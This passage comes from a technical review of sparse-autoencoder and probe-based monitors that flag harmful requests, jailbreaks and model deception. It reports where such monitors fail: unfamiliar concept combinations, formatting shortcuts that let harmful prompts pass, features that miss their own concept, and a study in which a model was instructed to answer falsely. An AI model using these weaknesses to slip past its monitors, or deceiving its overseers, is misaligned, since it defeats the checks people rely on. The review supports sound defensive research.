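A second algorithm learns a separate mask for each cluster and scores a response by how badly the SAE reconstructs it with that mask. The table compares both algorithms with two standard methods on raw activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average safe activation, relative to how much safe activations vary in each direction. A Gaussian mixture models the safe activations as a combination of several Gaussian distributions. The scores are average AUROCs for harmful requests, hateful text and jailbreaks,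 and the last column covers the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 4 26B | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | 0.937 | 0.856 | 0.904 |
| Learned masks | 0.912 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Mahalanobis distance, raw activations | 0.913 | 0.901 | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture, raw activations | 0.906 | 0.861 | 0.903 |
| Supervised linear probe, raw activations | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.978 |

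FreqMask-KM does best of the unsupervised methods on Llama but does worse than Mahalanobis distance on Gemma. On average, it matches the Gaussian mixture, which uses no SAE. The supervised probe beats them all, though it was trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of harm.

It is also unclear how much of FreqMask-KM's performance comes from local sparsity. On Llama, it scored 0.937 with or without the mask, although the mask added 0.090 on Gemma and 0.119 on OpenAI's GPT-oss 20B. The mask is the same for every cluster, and giving each cluster its own set of most frequent features lowered the five-model average from 0.904 to 0.790. Within a cluster, safe and unsafe responses typically activated almost the same masked features at different strengths, so a reader would learn little about whether a response was harmful from which features were active alone.

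Although the algorithm trains only on safe data, Chen and colleagues chose its settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. The settings matter a lot for some models. On Ministral 8B, AUROC was 0.914 with 50 clusters but about 0.77 with 25 or 100.

Unusual text is often harmless, which is a more serious problem for an operator. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text missing from the training data, FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to 0.712 on Llama and to 0.265, far worse than guessing, on the smallest model. Adjusting each cluster's scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the Llama figure to 0.978, slightly above a supervised probe's 0.967. But this adjustment requires labelled unsafe data, and the 1% used here was about 3,000 examples.

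### What the theorem covers

Chen and colleagues support the algorithm with a theorem that compares the detector fitted to n safe examples with an ideal version fitted to unlimited safe data. It bounds the share of new safe inputs that the two would classify differently. If the clusters are about equal in size, the part of the bound that comes from limited data is roughly proportional to

√(K × s / n)

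Here K is the number of clusters, and s is the largest number of masked features that vary within any cluster. Quadrupling the number of examples halves this part, and the SAE's total number of features doesn't appear in it. The total matters only for finding the right mask, where the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of that total.

The theorem doesn't bound the share of unsafe inputs the detector misses, which also depends on what those inputs look like. It takes the SAE as given and includes the clustering error without bounding it.

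The condition for finding the right mask is also strict. It requires

n ≥ 8 × log(4D / δ) / γ²

where δ is the accepted chance of failure and γ is the gap in frequency between the last feature in the mask and the first one left out. With about 165,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the gap must be at least 0.026. But if 400 features have frequencies between 0 and 1, the average gap from one to the next can't exceed 0.0025. The theorem therefore probably doesn't apply to the Llama experiment as it stands. A few wrong choices between features of nearly equal frequency may do little harm in practice.

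A supervised comparison in the same study is more favourable to SAE features. On Llama, linear probes on all the SAE features and on raw activations both had an AUROC of 0.972, but at a false-positive rate of 5%, the SAE probe caught 90.5% of unsafe responses and the raw-activation probe caught 74.8%. A small neural network on raw activations caught 91.3%, so the advantage may come from the SAE's non-linear encoder rather than from sparsity. Without a constant term, the SAE probe caught only 69.3%.

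### Why the assumption can fail

The sample-size argument assumes that test and training data come from the same source. Smith and colleagues' SAE probes had enough examples to do almost perfectly on familiar prompts, but they did worse than raw-activation probes on unfamiliar ones. The argument can't explain this result, for which Smith and colleagues suggest four possible reasons.

Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. If so, even an SAE that matched the model's own concepts exactly would need many features to express it. As the number of features needed, r, grows, the saving in labels disappears. With r = 400 and D = 16,384, r·log D is about 3,900, nearly as many as the 4,096 raw dimensions. Smith and colleagues would see this as a fundamental weakness of SAEs, because harmful intent is the kind of concept a monitor has to detect. The need for many features could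 also mean only that the concept is vague and depends on the labelers' values, but then it is surprising that a raw-activation probe transferred so well.

Even a simple concept may not match any single SAE feature. A feature for weapons might not activate on guns because the SAE has a separate feature for guns. A probe that used only the weapons feature would then miss some of the requests it was meant to catch.

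The SAE may also lack some of the relevant directions, so the probe has to approximate them with the features available. The loss that Smith and colleagues measured when they replaced activations with the SAE's reconstructions fits this explanation. Better SAEs could fix both missing and unclean features, and further training on chat data did narrow the gap.

Finally, the SAE may represent spurious patterns as cleanly as the true signal, so sparsity alone doesn't make a probe use the right features. But both Fomin and Kantamneni et al. gained little by deleting suspicious features, so this is unlikely to be the main cause in their experiments.

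Smith and colleagues suspect that several of these reasons apply at once, but can't tell from their results which ones do. This matters in practice because missing or unclean features are a reason to build better SAEs, while a concept that needs hundreds of features is a reason to use another method.

### New combinations of known concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied another failure that also affects raw-activation probes. A monitor's training data may include every concept in a request but never in that combination, as when a familiar kind of harm appears in an unfamiliar format. In experiments on artificial data, both linear probes and SAEs did badly on such combinations.

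Suppose a two-dimensional activation space holds three concepts with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and at most two are present at once. A probe has to detect whether concept 1's strength is above 0.5. In the training data, concept 1 appears with concept 2, and concept 2 appears with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never appear together.

When concept 1 is active at 0.9 and concept 2 at 0.8, the activation is (0.9, 0.8). When concepts 2 and 3 are active instead, the first coordinate is never above zero. A probe can therefore classify every training example correctly by checking whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5.

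Now concept 1 appears at 0.9 with concept 3 at 0.8. The activation is (0.9 − 0.8, −0.8), or (0.1, −0.8), and the probe misses concept 1. The correct test for this pair is whether the first coordinate minus the second exceeds 0.5, and here the difference is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. The full boundary bends, so no linear probe can match it. It bends because three concepts are represented in only two dimensions, and it would be flat in a space with one dimension per concept.

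The information is still there, because only one combination of two concepts with positive strengths produces (0.1, −0.8). A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation will find that combination. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave such a method the true concept directions and tested it with up to 10,000 concepts, it was about 97% accurate on new combinations.

An SAE's encoder computes every feature in one pass rather than by search, using weights fitted to the combinations in its training data. Replacing the encoder with a search didn't fix the SAEs' performance, because the directions they had learned were too inaccurate. More training data didn't close the gap either. An older method that alternates between finding the strengths and improving the directions reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but did worse than the linear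 probe with many more concepts. This supports the view that SAE probes can fail because of poor features even when the concept is simple.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions linear probes need. If at most k of m concepts are present at once, a non-linear method can recover their strengths from about k·log(m/k) dimensions, while linear probes for all the concepts need at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k). For a million concepts with 100 present, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate about 920 and 20,000 dimensions, ignoring constant factors. A typical model has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

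Linear probes can still work in practice, because the larger figure is for the worst possible combination of concepts. In the earlier example of 100 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the noise was only about 0.16 because the overlaps partly cancel. If all 100 overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.6, more than the signal of 1. A linear probe can therefore work well on ordinary text but fail when the overlaps happen to add up.

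Nobody has yet shown that this happens in a real monitor. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested real activations from Gemma-2-2B on eight text-classification datasets. The older method averaged 95.8%, raw-activation probes 95.6% and SAE features 94.6%. But these datasets don't hold out any combination of concepts, and no public benchmark does so for ordinary text.

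## What can people learn from the features a monitor uses?

SAE features let people see what a monitor relies on, and so far this has been most useful for finding faults in training data. A linear probe's score is the sum of each feature's weight multiplied by its pooled strength. In the earlier example, "Bob punches Joe", the violence feature contributed 1.5 × 2.1 = 3.15 and feature 3 contributed −0.8 × 0.9 = −0.72. A reader can list the largest contributions, look at texts that activate those features, and question or remove any features that seem irrelevant. A raw-activation probe's score can be broken down in the same way, but into dimensions that have no single meaning.

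Checking which features a monitor uses is still necessary when the monitor scores well on tests. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often classify accurately while relying heavily on spurious correlations.

### Faults in the training data

When Bricken and colleagues trained SAE probes on synthetic prompts about bioweapons, the probes often had a large negative weight on a feature for academic formatting instructions, such as a request for 2,000 words with headers in italics. The negative weight means that a prompt received a lower harmfulness score when the feature was active. The feature was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless, but a request for italics has no bearing on whether a prompt is dangerous.

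They then set the feature to zero and retrained the probe. Performance fell on most test sets, though not on the "human" one. The test sets had the same fault as the training data, so the fall doesn't mean that the feature helped to detect danger. Suppose 120 prompts in a test set ask for academic formatting, and 100 of these are harmless. A probe that treats formatting as a sign of harmlessness would score better on that test set, but it would gain nothing with real users who ask for such formatting equally often in harmful and harmless prompts.

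When phrases that activate the feature were added to harmful prompts, both the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe misclassified the prompts. The raw-activation probe had apparently learned the same shortcut, but a reader could not have seen this from its weights.

Smith and colleagues found a similar fault in an early version of their data on harmful intent. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts, from Alpaca, included questions, while the harmful ones, from HarmBench, were all instructions, so a probe could have learned to treat every question as harmless. They removed this and other formatting differences before training their final probes.

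Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but the feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Their probes read only the last token, and the AI-written passages ended more often in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A detector trained on these passages might fail if someone removed the trailing spaces.

Another feature helped Kantamneni and colleagues find wrong labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, so they looked at sentences that activated it strongly but were labelled grammatical. Many were clearly ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The researchers then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote contradicted about 25% of the labels.

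Some of that 25% may be the models' mistakes, since native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check. The sentences that activated the feature most strongly also include "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but grammatical.

On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single feature was more accurate than a probe on 128 features, which was more accurate than a raw-activation probe. This is weaker evidence for features than it seems, because the original labels are by definition wrong on all of these sentences. A probe that has learned the labels well therefore does badly on them, while a coin flip would get about half of them right.

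### Finding the same faults without an SAE

Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could reveal both of these faults. They ran their raw-activation probe for AI-written text on about 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and averaged the scores for each kind of token. Most of the highest averages were for punctuation. For CoLA, they listed the sentences labeled "grammatical" that an ordinary probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical. Most of these were truly ungrammatical, and the sentence about tobacco was among them.

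This weakens the claim that people need SAE features to audit a dataset. But Kantamneni and colleagues first found both faults with features, so they already knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues think simpler methods could have found their formatting problems, but aren't sure they would have noticed the question marks with only linear probes and without reading through the data. A fairer comparison would give each method to people who don't know what the faults are.

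Raw-activation probes may also become easier to interpret. Searching a text collection can only find existing examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write new examples. The model receives a direction in activation space, such as a probe's weight vector, and training rewards it for writing text whose activations point in nearly the same direction. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model.

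One test used directions for 334 known concepts. Each direction was the average activation on 48 texts with the concept minus the average on 48 texts without it, which is close to how a very simple probe works. Another language model was then given eight texts for a direction and had to pick the right concept from ten. It was right 95.8% of the time with the generated texts, compared with 61.4% with the best matches from a collection of 10 million tokens.

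De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't test monitoring probes. Their test measures success at finding the concept a direction is supposed to represent, whereas someone auditing a monitor is looking for what it wasn't supposed to learn. The texts generated for a direction also tend to be more alike than texts found in a collection, so they might show a probe's main pattern and miss a weaker one, such as a preference for academic formatting.

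### What features add

Kantamneni and colleagues see two remaining advantages of features. One is that they split a decision into parts. An ordinary probe has a single direction, so the examples that score highest on it tend to show only the most prominent pattern. If a bioweapons probe relies on pathogens, aerosols and academic formatting, a list of features can reveal the formatting even when the other two matter more.

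The other advantage is that websites such as Neuronpedia already have descriptions of many features. This saves work only if the descriptions are accurate, and in *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, only 25% of the features passed the harder of two tests, compared with 7% of individual neurons.

Features can also reveal patterns that nobody has labeled, which an ordinary probe can't do because it needs labels to train on. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for pairs of features that often occur together even though their descriptions have little in common. To test the method, they hid 10 texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed the combinations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only sometimes, depending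 on the order of the texts.

Jiang and colleagues then examined 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, an open language model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the responses, because many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language model they used for comparison did not find this pattern. Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, and it also did so for some programming questions, mostly those that had several parts and mentioned a character.

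Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs work best for discovering unknown concepts, and that the poor results of SAE probes concern a different task, detecting known concepts. Once a feature has pointed people to a possible pattern, they can check the data for it without the SAE. An unreliable feature therefore does little harm in an audit, but in a monitor it causes missed attacks or false alarms.

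An operator can therefore use features to clean the training data and then deploy a raw-activation probe, as Smith and colleagues in effect did. This provides much of the benefit without running an SAE on live traffic. The SAE can come from a different model, since it is used only to study the data. But this approach won't show a user or an auditor why the monitor flagged a particular passage.

### Deciding what is irrelevant

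Someone still has to decide whether a suspicious feature is a problem. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* examined detectors for AI-written peer reviews whose AUROC was suspiciously high, rounding to 1.0. One of the most important features responded to double colons after bold section headings, and was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by people. Another responded to opening square brackets, which were common in reviews by a Llama model. Features that counted towards a human author included ones for "I" at the start of a sentence and "seem" used to express an opinion.

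These formatting features resemble the punctuation feature that Kantamneni and colleagues considered spurious. But if a model uses the same odd formatting wherever it writes, the formatting is real evidence that the model wrote the text. The study therefore leaves whoever runs the detector to decide whether to rely on these features. The decision is easier when monitoring for dangerous requests, because formatting doesn't make a request safe.

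Deleting a suspicious feature may also change little, as in Fomin's experiments, because other features can take its place. Correcting the data is more reliable because it removes the pattern from every feature.

### Readable classifiers and their cost

If people need to understand each decision, the builder can choose a simpler classifier. Bricken and colleagues give an example of a decision tree with two levels. It first tests whether one feature is active, and the result determines which of two other features it tests next. The three features respond to mentions of dangerous or contagious pathogens, how to turn something into an aerosol, and how to keep a pathogen viable. The tree has only four paths, so a person can check them all.

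This simplicity reduces performance. Bricken and colleagues' trees worked best on held-out data with five levels, which allow up to 31 tests, but still did worse than logistic regression. A tree with two levels would probably do even worse.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* takes a less drastic approach, keeping logistic regression but discarding every feature whose description scores below 0.7 at predicting when the feature is active. The table shows the AUROC for detecting AI-written text in general. "Familiar" texts come from the same collection as the training data, and the other two columns are separate test sets. The SAEs had extra training on texts from the detection task.

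| Detector | Familiar texts | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| All SAE features | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Only well-described features | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

Discarding the poorly described features lowered AUROC by less than 0.01 on each test set. It lowered AUROC more for SAEs without the extra training, from 0.942 to 0.882 on the COLING test set. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the share of AI-written texts they detected on that test set fell from 82% to 61%.

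Both SAE detectors also did better on unfamiliar texts than the fine-tuned model. The study didn't test a probe on the original model's raw activations, though, so the advantage may come from those activations and not from the SAE features. The feature descriptions also gave reason for caution, because the most important features in the SAEs without extra training included ones for HTML code and standard software licence text, which indicate a text's source more than its author.

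*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) accepts a larger loss in accuracy for readability. Its probes predict whether an AI agent needs to use a tool and how risky the tool call is. Raw-activation probes were more accurate than SAE probes in all four comparisons, by 3.7 to 9.6 percentage points. The study still uses SAE features in its main design because high-stakes fields such as finance need monitors that people can audit. An operator could use a raw-activation probe to make the decision and SAE features to explain it, but the explanation might not match what the probe actually used.

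### How many features can a person read?

A list of features is readable only if it is short. Tillman and Mossing describe their ten-feature harassment monitor as the most extreme case. At 15 words per description, ten features take 150 words to describe, while the 1,000 that generally worked best take 15,000. The L1 penalty may shorten the list somewhat.

Reading only the largest contributions can be misleading. Suppose the ten largest together add 2 to the score, while 300 smaller ones subtract 0.01 each. The total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the monitor classifies the passage as harmless even though the ten largest contributions all suggest harm. Max-pooling makes this more likely because it collects features from the whole passage.

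On most of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, performance rose fairly smoothly as they added features, so there is often no natural cutoff for the list. On some datasets, performance jumped at a particular number of features. Someone building a monitor can measure performance at several list lengths and decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. A very short list may be too inaccurate for a task such as identifying politicians, which seemed to need several features.

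### What a prompted probe offers a reader

Anyone can read the question in a prompted probe, such as "Does the passage contain violence?" in Tillman and Mossing's template, but it describes what the operator wants to detect, not what the probe learns from the labels. If the annotators marked threats as violent but not news reports about a war, the probe will learn that distinction even though the question doesn't mention it. Reading the question also wouldn't show whether the probe relies on a shortcut such as length. David and Fomin found that the meaningless labels A and B helped about as much on average as the real ones, which is another reason not to treat the prompt as a description of the probe.

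The direction a prompted probe learns has no description, like that of any other raw-activation probe. Searching for its top examples takes more work than it does for an ordinary probe, which can score every token of a text in a single run. A prompted probe reads the token after the question, so each passage has to go through the template separately and gets one score. The search can find high-scoring passages, but it doesn't show which words are responsible.

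People can easily check a prompted probe by comparing its output with the model's own yes-or-no answer. It makes sense to start by reading the passages on which the two disagree. Some may have wrong labels, like the sentences in CoLA. For others, the annotators may have used a different definition of violence from the one in the question.

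## Can the descriptions of the features be trusted?

A list of features helps a reader only if the descriptions are true. Suppose a monitor relies on a feature described as "weapons". The texts that activate it may have little to do with weapons. Even if they do, the feature may miss many other texts about weapons. And a feature that tracks weapons perfectly may have no effect on what the model does. The usual scoring mainly tests whether a description fits the texts that activate the feature, so a good score doesn't rule out the other two problems.

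### Descriptions that don't fit

Kantamneni and colleagues took the feature that best predicted the labels in each of their datasets and had GPT-4o describe it. One feature recognised Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who relied on that description would probably delete the feature from a monitor as irrelevant and lose an almost perfect detector. GPT-4o could make such a mistake if the strongest examples it was shown happened to be lists of authors with Italian surnames.

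Another feature picked out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.782, but its description mentioned strings of numbers and mathematical notation. Kantamneni and colleagues think this feature really is unrelated to the subject and reflects a quirk of the dataset. Both cases pair a useful feature with an odd description, so someone has to read the texts that activate each feature to tell them apart.

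An SAE can have a high average description score even when many of the descriptions a reader looks up are bad. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers usually average over randomly chosen features, so a feature that is active on half of all tokens counts no more than one that is active on a few. Suppose 99 features have descriptions that score 0.9 and are each active on one token in 1,000, while another feature has a description that scores 0.5 and is active on every second token. The plain average is 0.90. Weighted by how often each feature is active, the average is 0.57, which is closer to the quality a reader would find when looking up the active features in a passage. Smith and colleagues also note that features are often hard to interpret when only weakly active.

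A description can fit the texts that activate a feature and still be misleading about the feature's effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes. They used a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples were disclaimers that the model is an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strong steering toward the feature removed the disclaimers entirely, although the description suggests it should have produced more of them. Steering half as strongly made the model answer like a contemplative philosopher, though most of those answers weren't fully coherent. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result, in which a collective "we"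 replaced the disclaimers.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the description gives a context in which the feature is active, but not the direction's effect on the model. They then screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no further coherent case. They report that steering strong enough to change the style had usually already ruined the text, so the screen can't show how common the problem is. The problem matters less for monitoring than for steering, because a monitor reads features at their ordinary strengths, where a description of the context may be enough.

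### Concepts the features miss

Researchers describe a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Monitoring starts instead from a concept and needs a feature that activates on texts containing it. The match between concept and feature can be much worse in this direction.

Two known faults of SAEs cause such gaps. In feature splitting, an SAE has several narrow features, such as ones for handguns, rifles and knives, where a person would expect a single feature for weapons. In feature absorption, mentioned earlier, a general weapons feature doesn't activate on guns because a separate gun feature activates on them instead.

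A small example shows why training encourages absorption. Suppose the model represents "weapon" as direction w and the extra information "it is a gun" as direction g. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. A text about a knife has the activation w, and a text about a gun has w + g. An SAE with one feature for w and one for g can rebuild both activations, but it needs two active features for the gun. If the second feature's direction is w + g instead, that feature can rebuild the gun text alone:

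| | Active on the knife text | Active on the gun text | Sparsity penalty for the gun text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features w and g | w | w and g | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Features w and w + g | w | w + g | √2, or about 1.41 |

The penalty here multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favors the second because its penalty is lower. Its "weapons" feature is active on knives but not on guns. A raw-activation probe along w would not miss guns, because w·(w + g) is 1, the same score as for the knife.

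The usual test of a description would be unlikely to reveal that a feature described as "weapons" does not activate on guns. If one random text in 1,000 mentions a gun, a typical set of 50 non-activating texts has only about a 5% chance of including one. The description could therefore get a nearly perfect score.

For a monitor, these misses are more dangerous than a badly worded description, because an operator who sees that the weapons feature was inactive will naturally conclude that the passage didn't mention weapons. A probe with many features can compensate if its training data contain labelled requests about guns, since it can then use the gun feature too. It can't do this for kinds of weapons missing from the training data, which are the ones the operator was relying on the general feature to catch. The "living room" feature that didn't activate on the French phrase failed in a similar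 way, though because of language.

Smith and colleagues list absorption and poor sensitivity (features missing cases of their own concept) among their reasons for doubting SAEs. They also say that one design, the Matryoshka SAE, has made substantial progress on absorption. Its training requires a small group of features to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. The small group may have no gun feature, so its general weapons feature has to cover guns as well.

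### Could a random SAE look just as good?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has the same weakness. They cite earlier work in which several methods, including SAEs and probes, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives.

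Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The first used artificial activations, so the true directions were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. To measure recovery, they compared each true direction with the most similar direction in the SAE.

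When all the true features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic test, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

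The features in this test are crowded. With 20 active in 100 dimensions, their overlaps add up to noise of about 0.45 against a signal of 1, compared with 0.16 in the earlier example of 100 features in 4,096 dimensions, so real SAEs may do better. But the test also leaves out the tendency of real features to occur together, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder. Crowding alone didn't make the task impossible, since TopK succeeded when the features were equally common.

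The loss of rare features is worrying for monitoring because requests about nerve agents are rare in the general text used to train most SAEs. Adding biology texts, as Bricken and colleagues did, is one way to make the relevant concepts more common. The test also gives some support to Tillman and Mossing's choice of TopK for training, though even TopK missed more than half of the features in the realistic version.

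The second test used real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network was random. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values. Another fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above. The table gives the study's main comparison.

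| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on the single best feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row measures whether swapping some features can, for example, make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

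These figures make SAEs look worse than they are, because the soft-frozen version isn't very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its initial direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to one perpendicular to the initial direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space typically overlap by only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen version can still learn a lot. The versions with fully fixed parts did worse on most measures. With a fixed decoder, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

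So training clearly improves the features, but in one comparison, a probe on the single best feature reached 0.70 with a fixed random decoder, the same as with the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance, like the regions in the salmon's brain. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Someone building a monitor could use the same method and train a second probe on a partly random SAE. If the second probe's feature list looks just as convincing, the original list is weak evidence that the monitor has found the right concepts.

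### Does the model use the feature?

A monitor for harmful requests only has to recognise what the user wants, so its features don't need to affect the model's behaviour. Whether they do matters more for a monitor of the model's own conduct. A feature may accompany lying in the training data without contributing to it, and the model could then lie when the feature is inactive.

Descriptions are a poor guide to which features matter. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what a model's layers compute. Both features respond to the colour green, and their strongest examples looked alike. Both were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass, but suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature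 turned out to concern the codes that web pages use for colours. When the question asked for green's code, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

Anthropic's researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each one feeds into. They then tested this method on 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.46, barely better than guessing, when given only the strongest examples, which most feature descriptions are based on. Adding the later features improved the score to 0.38, and adding the words each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.36.

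Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used SAE features to distinguish what a probe detects from what drives the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false. Their probe, a single direction in the raw activations, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in the feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features from the activations and measured how often the model's answer changed and how far the probe's score moved relative to its original size.

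| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Model's choice most sensitive to them | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's score three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. The top row shows that the probe wasn't the problem, because removing features chosen by combining their match to the probe with how strongly they were active changed almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction (18.1%). A feature can match the probe's direction closely and still contribute little because it is rarely active. For example, a match of 0.9 with a typical strength of 0.1 contributes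 0.09, while a match of 0.3 with a strength of 4 contributes 1.2. Someone who wants to explain a monitor's decision should therefore list contributions instead of weights.

Tiwari and colleagues changed up to 27% of answers by removing features high in both rankings, but they had to remove 54 features to do so. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared features and those high only in the probe's ranking was smaller. Removing 28 shared features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for 28 features high only in the probe's ranking. Removing the shared features also did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The main results come from one model, one layer and a probe on raw activations, so they may not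 carry over to a probe trained on SAE features.

Removing features one at a time can also hide what they do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen3-1.7B that they could suppress separately without damaging the model's recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, the instructions were still grammatical but had lost their content, with placeholders instead of nouns. Random changes of the same overall size rarely had this effect. This fits Fomin's suggestion that other features make up for deleted ones.

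### Why imperfect features can still be useful

Smith and colleagues argue that the rough picture SAEs give of what a model is doing may be enough to investigate a strange failure or to notice that the model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. They doubt that SAEs find a model's "true" concepts, and aren't sure that such concepts exist. They are most hopeful about exploratory debugging, where nobody knows in advance what to look for, and their own SAE features had already exposed faults in a dataset.

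This defence, like Peng and colleagues' argument about discovering unknown concepts, is weaker when applied to an SAE monitor, because the monitor's descriptions are supposed to let people trust its decisions without checking each one.

### How the laboratories' priorities have changed

The two companies that did much of the early work on SAEs have since moved towards more practical goals. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team scaled back its basic research on SAEs, suggesting that the field had invested too much in them, but kept them as one tool among several. It planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length, and the differences between versions of a model. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on problems that matter for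 safety.

Anthropic kept working on SAEs for longer. The June issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls them a valuable tool and introduces a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. On December 3, 2026, however, Lindsey announced that the interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

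Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in some of its working monitors, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

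### Reading activations without an SAE

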